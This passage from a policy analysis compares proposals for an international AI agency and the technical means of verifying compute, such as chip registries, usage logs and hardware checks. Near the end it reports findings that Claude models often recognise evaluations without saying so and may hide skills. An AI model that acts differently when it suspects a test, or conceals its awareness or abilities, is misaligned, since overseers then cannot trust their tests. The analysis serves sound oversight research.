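Inspections come last because governments and companies tend to resist them. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection obstructed arms control during the Cold War. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, fearing for its trade secrets. Like the IAEA, the new agency would also give countries a reason to join. It would help them acquire AI skills and computing infrastructure.

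A country that broke the rules would face a penalty under a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield models on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. To enforce this, they would first give every advanced chip an identity number in a shared registry, then audit who held the chips. Later chips might have built-in security features, such as one that times a chip's response to a signal, since a chip smuggled to a distant country would take slightly longer to respond.

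A leading country that lost access to new chips would quickly fall behind. Belfield thought the largest training runs might grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 2030, or nearly fourfold a year. On that trend, after one year without new chips the country would have about a quarter of the computation it needed to keep up, and after two years about a fourteenth. But it could still finish any run it had already started.

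The last part of the plan is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and the main companies would train frontier models together, much as several countries developed the F-35 fighter. Belfield considers this safer and more legitimate than private or purely national projects, but less feasible. The joint project would also recreate the conflict of interest that discredited the Atomic Energy Commission, because governments would be regulating a project they partly owned.

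Belfield uses the nuclear precedent loosely when he describes the IAEA as monitoring the safety of power plants, because the agency can review plant safety only by invitation. An AI agency that judged whether a training run was safe would need a power that the IAEA lacks.

The plan also depends on US export controls on chips, which Belfield expected to last because both parties supported them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. An international agency could not rely on withholding chips if one government could resume sales for its own reasons.

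### An organisation that certifies countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would normally leave governments to regulate their own companies. It would set minimum standards, then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. The standards might require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent its chips to an unlicensed company.

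Countries would enforce the standards through trade. Members would refuse products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell chips to that country. In a stronger version, a country would have to adopt these bans to get its own certificate. International punishment usually fails because each government hopes another will take on the burden. Under this scheme, every member would punish by default, and governments would have to cooperate to avoid doing so. However, Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one large market left, others could follow in a chain.

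The proposals borrow this design mainly from aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee their airlines. It cannot ground an aircraft, but national regulators use its standards to decide which countries' airlines may fly to theirs. In May 2021, for example, the US regulator, the FAA, judged Mexico's oversight inadequate, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until September 2023.

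The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks then treat those countries with suspicion. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that being on the "grey list" reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

The main reason to keep international staff out of companies is secrecy. Inspectors who understood a developer's methods well enough to judge them could pass them to a rival. Suppose a company discovers how to train models with a tenth of the computation. An international body would want to know, because its compute threshold would now be too high, but the company's government would not want the discovery to reach China or Russia. If only the national regulator inspects the company, fewer people learn the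 secret. Trager and colleagues concede that the technical standards may still reveal what the best developers know.

A certificate is also only as reliable as the regulator behind it. Most countries let the Boeing 737 MAX fly largely because the FAA, one of the most respected regulators in the world, had approved it. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day, and most other countries grounded it before the FAA did. An audit of a regulator's laws, budget and staff can easily miss a bad decision about one product.

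Laws are also easier to audit than their results. Trager and colleagues report that compliance with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but FATF found that many countries still had trouble taking effective action against money laundering.

The two designs overlap, because a small country without its own experts could ask the certifying organisation to monitor its companies. To support this option, Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared the agency to a company that inspects lifts. A sign saying that the building's owner had checked the lift would be less convincing than one from an outside inspector. The same reasoning applies to large countries, but they would monitor their own companies.

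As a compromise, the international body could repeat some of each regulator's checks. Suppose ten companies each do two frontier training runs a year, and one government helps to falsify the records of a single run. If the body rechecks five of the twenty runs at random, it has a one-in-four chance of picking the falsified one. With so few runs, it could realistically recheck them all. Secrecy would still be a problem, and the rechecks would miss any run that nobody had declared.

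### Chesterman's red lines and Altman's forum

In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) proposed a much narrower role for an international agency. Industry standards would deal with most risks and national governments would enforce the law. The agency would guard a few "red lines": weapons without meaningful human control, AI that people cannot control or contain, and AI systems that nobody can trace to an owner. In return for accepting these limits, countries would get help with beneficial uses of AI.

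Governments would probably find a short list easier to accept. But deciding which systems are uncontrollable is one of the hardest judgements in AI safety, and Chesterman mostly postponed it. He suggested that states agree on the principle of human control and periodically review whether progress towards general AI called for limits on research.

The agency would also receive warnings of AI emergencies that could cross borders, and it would coordinate the response. Chesterman doubted that governments would volunteer such warnings, since the Soviet Union had at first kept quiet about Chernobyl. He expected them to accept a duty to warn, if not before the first real AI emergency, then soon after it. The nuclear precedent supports this, because states adopted the convention on notification five months after Chernobyl.

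Sam Altman's proposals have changed more than once. In May 2023, he cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate, according to Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. He called for such a body again in February 2026, adding that it should be able to "rapidly respond" to events, Outlook India reported. By June, he was describing something closer to a club.

Altman raised the idea of an international forum at a lunch with G7 leaders in France on 17 June. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who hoped common standards would help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". Access was a pressing concern because the Trump administration had just cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly compared the forum to the Financial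 Stability Board, which he once chaired. That board coordinates financial regulators but cannot bind them.

Altman proposed in the *Financial Times* on 1 July that the United States lead the forum. The forum would set standards, analyse risks, and make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He also wanted it to restrain the AI companies and the commercial pressure on them to race.

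These two aims conflict. Belfield's agency would reward countries with chips and Trager's organisation with trade, but Altman's forum would reward them with the products of the companies it was meant to restrain. A government that depended on those products would have good reason not to upset the companies or Washington. The reward would also be a weaker incentive whenever a country could download a model nearly as good.

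Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that governments and civil society join the companies in writing the standards. It treats voluntary standards as only suggestions, and cites the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as evidence that international standards can have real penalties.

### Who would do what

| Task | Level | Belfield | Trager and colleagues | Chesterman |
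|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Company | Publishes its own safety policy | Contributes expertise | Develops most technical standards with the rest of the industry |
| | National regulator | Sets binding rules above a compute threshold | Applies international standards in its own rules | Applies national law to most uses of AI |
| | International body | Develops common standards | Sets minimum standards | Oversees a few red lines |
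| Checking compliance | Company | Submits a safety case; reports chip use | Submits training plans and test results | Follows industry standards |
| | National regulator | Audits data centres and arranges tests | Monitors companies and data centres | Supervises companies, with help from an AI ombudsperson |
| | International body | Monitors projects remotely, then on site | Audits countries; monitors companies if a state asks | Shares information that helps to trace dangerous systems |
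| Stopping an activity | Company | Must halt an unauthorised run | Must stop if it loses its licence | Unspecified |
| | National regulator | Can refuse a training run or a release | Can refuse or withdraw a licence | Can enforce national bans |
| | International body | Can find a country non-compliant, which cuts off its chips | Can refuse or withdraw a country's certificate | Relies on states and, in extreme cases, the UN Security Council |
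| Responding to an accident | Company | Unspecified | Pays for harm under liability law | Unspecified |
| | National regulator | Watches for unexpected risks after release | Penalises violations | Leads the response with the rest of government |
| | International body | Unspecified | Shares information about new risks | Receives warnings and helps to coordinate |

Altman's forum would set standards and analyse risks, but he has not explained who would check companies or stop them.

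None of the three plans lets the international body order a company to stop. It can only act against the country, which is slower and punishes companies that have done nothing wrong. Accident response gets the least attention, and only Chesterman describes how a warning would be passed between countries. Either of the other plans could adopt his notification system without changing anything else.

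### One model under both designs

Suppose both designs are fully in force, and a Canadian company plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and later sell access to it in Japan.

The company first needs chips from abroad. Under Belfield's design, the seller confirms that Canada meets the agency's standards and records the sale in the registry. If Canada has refused to cooperate with the agency, the sale does not go ahead, even if the company has been careful. Under Trager's design, the Canadian regulator licenses the data centre, and the seller's government may require Canada to hold a certificate.

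Next the company submits its training plan. In Belfield's version, the Canadian regulator would review a safety case and approve or refuse it, and the international agency would have no vote. If the company trained the model anyway, the data centre's reports should reveal a large unapproved job, and the regulator could halt it. Trager's version is similar at this stage. The company applies for a licence and describes its data, methods and hardware, and the data centre must turn the company away if it has no licence. Both designs handle a disobedient company reasonably well as long as the regulator does its job.

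The two proposals differ most once training begins. Belfield's agency checks the chips remotely and may send inspectors. If Canada refused to let them in, the agency could declare it non-compliant. Other countries would then stop selling chips to Canada, but the company could finish the model on the chips it already had, unless they contained hardware that let someone disable them from abroad. Under Trager's design, no international inspectors visit. If the Canadian regulator was ignoring violations, the certifying organisation might not find out until its next audit, when the model could already be on sale.

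Before the model is released in Canada, the national regulator reviews the test results. It can demand more tests or safeguards, or refuse permission. If it approves a dangerous model, neither international body can overrule it.

Japan then has to decide whether to admit the model. Under Trager's design, Japan checks whether Canada has a certificate and, if it doesn't, bans the model and products made with it. Under the stronger version of that design, Japan could lose its own certificate if it ignores this rule. Belfield proposes no import rule, so Japan would presumably test the model itself or accept the Canadian results. If the company published the model's weights, people in Japan could download them whatever either government decided.

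The international body could also fail to act because its members disagreed about Canada. Japan could then assess Canadian regulation itself, as the FAA does with foreign aviation regulation, and chip-exporting countries could impose their own controls.

Belfield's agency would probably notice a failing regulator sooner, while Trager's organisation gives other countries a clearer way to keep out a model developed under that regulator. Governments could combine the two, with international checks at the few largest data centres and certificates for everything else. This looks stronger than either plan alone, but it would also be harder to negotiate.

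### AI as software

Many of the researchers in Hatz's review concluded that governments should combine parts of several institutions rather than copy the IAEA or any other single one. Outside that literature, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the nuclear comparison distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. These rules are useful for medicine or banking, but they would not cover a dangerous model that a company used only for its own research.

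To the objection that AI is mostly software, Belfield replies that only the finished model is intangible. He estimated that the largest training run of 2030 could draw 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people, which is difficult to hide. (Whether inspectors could count the computation inside such a building is a separate, technical question.)

This reply works well for training but poorly for what comes afterwards. Trager and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many more people could use a stolen copy than could have trained the original. Enriched uranium, unlike a model, cannot be copied, and stealing some reduces the original stock. An agency focused on chips would therefore have to act before a model leaked.

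### Disagreement about the risk

In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) concluded from nuclear history that states act together only after they agree that a threat is credible. He thought nobody had yet established how AI could cause a global catastrophe. Afina and Lewis also saw no hard evidence of such a risk at the time. They preferred an international body that would assemble evidence for governments, as the UN's climate panel does, and national controls on AI releases like those for medicines.

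Belfield answers that testing can provide the missing evidence. If government testers repeatedly find that new models help people build biological weapons, officials no longer have to argue from speculation. Governments could also have both a scientific panel and an agency.

But agreement about danger may not be enough. The Baruch Plan failed even though nobody in 1946 doubted that atomic bombs were catastrophic. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a work included in Hatz's review, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China would need a similar common interest in limiting AI. They might find one in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, which would not require either to trust the other's military.

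### Private companies and Grossi's doubts

Private companies own many of the nuclear plants whose operators supply data for IAEA safeguards, and national law makes them cooperate. This weakens the objection that a treaty between states would not reach AI developers. Critics raise it because private companies develop most frontier models, whereas governments built the first atomic bombs and reactors. Capture by the industry is a more serious risk, since AI companies employ most of the experts who could write the standards.

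Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has also expressed doubts. In July 2026 RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) reported that he opposed global control of AI, though his quoted words were milder than the headline. He said he was not a great supporter of "AI governance", because developments in Russia, China and the United States were too complex for anyone to manage together. He favoured a practical approach with some common criteria, and wanted to work with leading companies to obtain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company.

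These remarks come from a single interview with a Russian state news agency, so they deserve some caution, but they fit what he had said elsewhere. In April, speaking as a candidate in the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series*, he said that international bodies with clear, agreed mandates tend to work very well. He gave aviation, shipping and telecommunications as examples, and called AI "a bigger debate than that".

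Grossi seems to be arguing against a broad mandate more than against any international role. A body that only audited national regulators, or only checked the largest data centres, might satisfy his test. His comparison with Rosatom is less helpful, because the Russian government owns that company. An AI agency would have to deal with competing private companies whose governments might want to protect them.

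### Exemptions for the leading states

The nuclear-weapon states exempted their military programmes from IAEA inspection, and the leading AI countries could do the same. Trager and colleagues propose excluding military AI from the start, because arms control is slow and most frontier development is civilian. This makes an agreement easier but creates a loophole, because a government could take over a company's most dangerous project and declare it military.

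Belfield's chip penalty would also be weakest against the countries that matter most, China and the United States. He thinks the first version of his agency would probably exclude China. The United States relies on Taiwan to make chips and on the Netherlands for essential machinery, but it designs many of the best chips, and its allies in East Asia would be unlikely to cut it off because they depend on it for their defence.

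A trade ban has somewhat better prospects, since even American companies want to sell in Europe and Japan. But FATF's record is discouraging. In 2016 it rated the United States non-compliant with its recommendation on identifying the real owners of companies, yet it has never put the country on its grey or black list. A certifying organisation would face the same temptation to treat large countries more leniently than small ones.

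Chesterman accepts that powerful states may need to be given some privileges to get them to join. After countries eradicated smallpox, for example, they destroyed their stocks of the virus except for samples in the United States and Russia. That compromise at least left both states with the same duty to guard a small, known quantity. An AI treaty could similarly give the leading countries more votes or board seats but apply the same checks to their largest data centres as to everyone else's, since exempting those centres would be much more damaging.

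### Slow diplomacy

International institutions usually take years to create, which is slow compared with AI development. Watson, writing for the Hudson Institute in 2023, argued that the IAEA model had already failed. Belfield disagrees, citing the agency's success in developing safeguards and detecting violations, but he notes that its standard agreement for comprehensive inspections appeared about thirteen years after the IAEA was founded. He therefore expects an AI agency to take years or even decades to develop.

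In late 1944, 52 governments took little more than a month to negotiate the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Trager and colleagues hoped for similar speed, with states agreeing on the structure of an AI organisation within six months of a summit planned for late 2023, but the G7 was still discussing a much looser forum in June 2026. Although the aviation convention was negotiated quickly, ICAO did not begin compulsory safety audits of its members until 1999, more than fifty years later.

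A small group of countries could start without a worldwide treaty. Trager and colleagues suggest a private or partly private body that would update its technical standards as the technology changed, while national laws would require companies to follow them. This would help keep rules such as compute thresholds up to date. But governments would be no quicker to withdraw a certificate or cut off chips, because doing so would still strain diplomatic relations. Members could agree in advance on short deadlines and automatic penalties, so that a country under investigation could not delay action for a year by arguing about procedure.

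## Technical studies of what an AI inspector could verify

Automatic penalties are useful only if inspectors can establish that somebody broke the rules. No such AI inspectorate exists, so the evidence on what one could find comes from engineering analyses, prototypes and features that chipmakers built for other purposes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into four grades: those governments could deploy now, those that need ordinary engineering, those that need several years of research, and a few that are speculative. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work up to April 2026, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead in private.

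### What an inspector could count

Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium because every nuclear bomb requires one or the other. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which is expensive, made in very few factories and necessary for training a frontier model. Data and algorithms are much harder to track because people can copy them at almost no cost.

But a chip is more like a centrifuge than a lump of uranium. Counting centrifuges tells an inspector how fast a plant could enrich uranium, and counting chips tells an inspector how fast a company could compute. To find out whether the company has trained a forbidden model, the inspector also needs to know what the chips did and for how long:

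**Operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds**

A data centre with 100,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training), would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. An AI agency would therefore need to account for both chips and computation, and computation is much harder to check.

Chips are also harder to detect in transit. Border sensors can pick up some nuclear material, but chips give off no radiation, as Ansari points out.

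### Chip registries and location checks

Belfield proposes a chip registry, which would reveal any gap between the chips factories made and the chips owners can show an inspector. Ansari thinks a registry needs only ordinary engineering, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips of this class in 2023. National export-control offices could run the first registries, and an international body could later combine them.

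The chips already in use are a bigger problem, because a new registry would start without them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a treaty under which intelligence and police agencies would look for these chips through a combination of sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers and inspections. This is closer to a criminal investigation than to accounting, and nobody has tried it on this scale.

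Some chips have certainly gone missing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US Justice Department case about a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 for an H100, the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues use, that is around 5,000 chips.

A location check times a chip's reply to a signal from a server in a known place. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal travels faster, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A slow reply proves much less, since ordinary network delays could explain it. The method can therefore confirm an honest declaration of a chip's location, but it cannot find a missing chip.

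Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. A software version needs only engineering work, but one that could withstand a determined owner needs research. A national regulator could run the checks on exported chips, or two rival governments could each run their own servers.

### Data centre declarations and visits

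Governments could declare their large data centres to an international agency, as they declare nuclear plants. Electricity use would provide a rough check on these declarations. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 H100s draw roughly 140 megawatts, which is difficult to hide from a grid operator or an infrared satellite. A thousand draw about 1.4 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a commercial site. Power data also cannot show whether a site is training AI or running a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

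Inspectors on site can do much better, at least for chips the owner has declared. Suppose 1,000 of a centre's 100,000 chips are missing or altered. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, the chance of finding nothing wrong is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. They could do this in a day or two with a list of serial numbers.

Ansari rates site visits as deployable now because they need no new technology. However, inspectors who count chips learn little about what the chips have been used to compute. A stricter audit would combine short-notice visits with hardware tests and continuous monitoring, but Ansari cites Brundage and colleagues, who judge this "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". National regulators would probably make most of the visits, since they already have legal authority over the sites, while an international agency would need each government's permission.

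### Usage reports

To bill customers, cloud companies already record who uses their chips, for how long and with how much network traffic. A national regulator could ask for these records today, but the records do not cover developers that run their own data centres. Those developers would have to keep logs for the regulator.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes what such a log would contain. Each entry records a job's chip-hours, chip type, user, model, data and purpose, such as research or serving customers. The company adds up the entries and publishes the share of computation that goes to each purpose. In one illustration, a company uses 66% of its computation to make models more capable, and cuts this to 20% under an agreement to slow down. National auditors could examine the entries while an international body saw only the totals, which would protect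 most trade secrets.

Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of all the company's computation, the error could still be too large. For a company with a million chips, it would equal the output of 60,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in 48 days. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at Japan's Rokkasho plant, where a small percentage error is also a large absolute amount.

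Auditors would also have to agree on what the jobs were for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, found the boundary between capabilities work and other work too fuzzy for a perfect definition. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. This rule is sensible, but it would lead to disputes that nuclear inspectors never have, because everyone agrees on what counts as plutonium.

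Software can help auditors choose which jobs to examine. Ansari reports that programs trained on power use, network traffic and similar signals recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But most of the alarms could still be false. If a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are AI training, a program that classifies 95% of each kind correctly would flag 19 of the 20 but also 49 of the other 980. Nobody has systematically tested these programs on customers who try to evade detection.

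Belfield describes another method, in which the auditor sends challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is busy, which protects the customer's privacy, but the auditor must then find out why it is busy.

### Hardware features

Chips could in principle produce their own evidence. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak against an owner who wants to falsify their readings. A more ambitious design would add a second processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip. Nobody has built a working version for this purpose.

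The H100 also has a protected area that could one day let a developer prove a fact about a job, such as its total number of operations, without revealing the model. The version Ansari reviewed worked on only one chip at a time, but frontier training uses thousands together. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support groups of chips.

An inspector might instead check the training itself. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, and the inspector would later rerun a few stretches of training to see whether the results matched. This would expose a false description of a training run, but it could take a lot of computing. Rerunning 1% of a 10²⁶-operation run would occupy 1,000 chips for 29 days, and both the developer and the inspector would have to trust the computers used.

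Off-switches would go beyond verification by making a chip stop working unless an authority regularly renewed its permission. The circuits would be so small that 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100 chip. The politics would be much harder, because whoever held the keys could shut down another country's data centres. Some designers suggest requiring the consent of several governments, but Ansari rates such shared control as speculative.

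Ansari argues that these features need not be impossible to defeat. The seals that nuclear inspectors put on containers show whether somebody has opened the containers, though they don't prevent it. An AI chip that recorded tampering would give inspectors similar evidence.

Even this would take years. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to spread widely, so a project that began in 2026 would finish between about 2031 and 2034. The few governments that control advanced chipmaking could require the new features, but Ansari expects that control to weaken between 2032 and 2036.

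| Method | What it would detect | Readiness | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips missing between the factory and the declared owner | Needs engineering | National export-control offices, later an international body |
| Location check | Chips that cannot confirm their declared location | Needs engineering; research for a tamper-resistant version | National regulators, or two governments checking each other |
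| Power monitoring | Large undeclared data centres | Available for rough detection | National governments and an international body |
| Site visit | Missing or altered chips at a declared site | Available | National regulators; an international agency with permission |
| Usage report | Large jobs that a company did not declare | Cloud records available; full logs proposed | Companies, with national auditors |
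| Chip meters and training checks | False claims about a training run | Needs research | National regulators and an international agency |
| Model tests | Dangerous abilities or behaviour in a model that the tester receives | In use, with growing limits | Companies and national AI security institutes |

### Domestic, bilateral and multilateral checks

Ansari groups the hardware mechanisms into three layers. Domestic regulation would use cloud records, identity checks on customers, software that detects AI training, and licences for large training runs. Agreements between two governments would add location checks and controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. A multilateral treaty would need chip meters, proof of how a company trained its model, and hardware that enforces the rules. Companies supply the information for all three layers, so they have no layer of their own.

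The domestic tools are mostly ready, but Ansari expects the full treaty system to take six to eight years or more. The main exception is site visits, which treaty inspectors could start as soon as governments agreed. The studies therefore provide much stronger support for a national regulator that checks companies now than for an international agency that could catch a government cheating.

Ansari recommends building the layers in this order and says nuclear governance also began with agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. However, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, two years before the two countries signed their first treaty limiting their own nuclear arsenals. An agreement between the United States and China would make a multilateral AI treaty much more useful, but other countries could start work on common registries without that agreement.

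### A thousand hidden chips

If the owner of the 100,000 chips hid 1% of them from inspectors, the hidden 1,000 would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Accounting for 99% of the chips therefore seems sufficient.

It would not stay good enough for long, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. After two years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take a thirty-sixth as many, and the hidden chips could train it in about 80 days.

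| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5 days | 16 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 19 hours | 80 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3 hours | 13 days |

The table may exaggerate the speed of the change. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an invented example, one technique makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. If efficiency on the hidden chips improved only threefold a year, the chips would need nearly 11 months after two years and about 107 days after three. That would give inspectors about an extra year.

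The hidden chips would also reproduce only an old capability, since the declared chips would benefit from the same improvements. A government that wants a military lead over its rivals gains less from a model that is two years behind, but a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon is still dangerous after better models appear.

Scher and colleagues respond by proposing a treaty with much lower limits. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring above 10²², and prohibit keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and five years to reach 10²⁴. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored sites.

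These limits would rule out training another model like DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, because better algorithms would soon make the limits too high. Inspectors would then have to monitor research as well as hardware, and a chip registry would not help them monitor research.

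### The trouble with 10²⁶

Some leading models already fall below the usual American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors who rely on it may miss them even if no chips are hidden. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that.

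The word "most" allows for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the news bad for agreements that rely on compute verification, but another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10²⁶. One such model would make the company a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act, which would then require a report on each new frontier model. A threshold that identifies companies is therefore less fragile than one that identifies individual models, though it would still miss a very efficient company whose models all stayed below it.

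Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said people had generally overestimated how much computation Claude models needed, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Companies usually keep these figures secret from competitors. Regulators therefore cannot safely enforce a computation threshold using public estimates and need access to company logs.

Anthropic is still easy to find if an inspector looks at all its chips. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10²⁶ operations, which takes about 69 million chip-hours in the example above, would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. A company would be much less likely to fall below the threshold by accident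 if the rule covered its total computation rather than single training runs.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, as Anthropic proposes, would help for a while. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers will need only a tenth of the computation for a given capability after about 15 months. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow it to do by itself.

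Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel lower the compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given test score with less computation than before. They chose a compute threshold because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Updating it would rely on broad tests of ability, which is a more modest use of testing, but even a compute threshold would then need reasonably good model tests.

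Another option is to measure the partly trained model. Kaplan discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to set limits partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. But it leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn much of what makes them useful for tasks such as writing code. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute longer, which neither loss nor a count of training operations would measure.

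### Why copied weights escape the count

A trained model is stored as data that can be copied. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing, and a chip registry would not show the copying because no chip has moved.

A one-terabyte model would fit in the memory of 13 H100s, fewer than the 16 that even the strict treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Smaller models run on an ordinary laptop.

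Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. People can run these models on their own machines, with no cloud company keeping records. They can also modify a model with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it, too little for any practical compute threshold to catch.

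The national regulator therefore has to check such a model before publication. An international agency would learn about the release at the same time as everyone else, unless governments agreed to notify it beforehand.

Gomes warns against simply restricting open models. Many countries have too few chips to train their own models and rely on downloaded ones, so a ban could drive users to providers that nobody oversees. Gomes would build safeguards into the hardware that runs the models. That might work for future data centres, but it would not cover the computers people already own.

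### Models that suspect a test

Testing a model avoids many of these problems because it measures abilities directly, even if the developer used little computation. National AI security institutes already do this, and an international agency could repeat some of their tests. But testers can examine only the models they receive, so they still need chip accounts or informants to learn about secret models.

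Models have also begun to suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports the institute's tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

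The model might be just as suspicious of real work, so the 96% figure does not mean that it can tell tests from real work. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites more direct evidence from earlier UK tests, in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so testers cannot rely on a model to mention what it has noticed. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

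Tests of ability should be less affected than tests of behaviour when a model suspects it is being tested, because a model cannot fake a skill it lacks. If it gives expert help with a biological weapon, the tester has learned that it can, whether or not it suspected a test. A poor result is less reassuring, because the model may be hiding a skill. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities are also becoming harder to measure for other reasons, at least in AI research.

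Apollo Research (2026), which also tests models, argues that outside evaluators now need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. Without it, governments may soon have trouble verifying claims that a model will stay under control. A national institute could plausibly get this access under its own country's law, but an international agency would be asking for the secrets that Trager and colleagues wanted to protect by keeping its inspectors out of companies.

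## What AI companies do now to control themselves

AI developers already have the access outside inspectors would need, since they own the models and the logs. Most public evidence about how they use that access comes from their own documents. Outsiders can read a company's safety framework, see when the company changed it, and check whether a promised report came out on time. They usually can't check the test results behind the report, and they may not know about a model the company uses only internally.

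### The Seoul commitments

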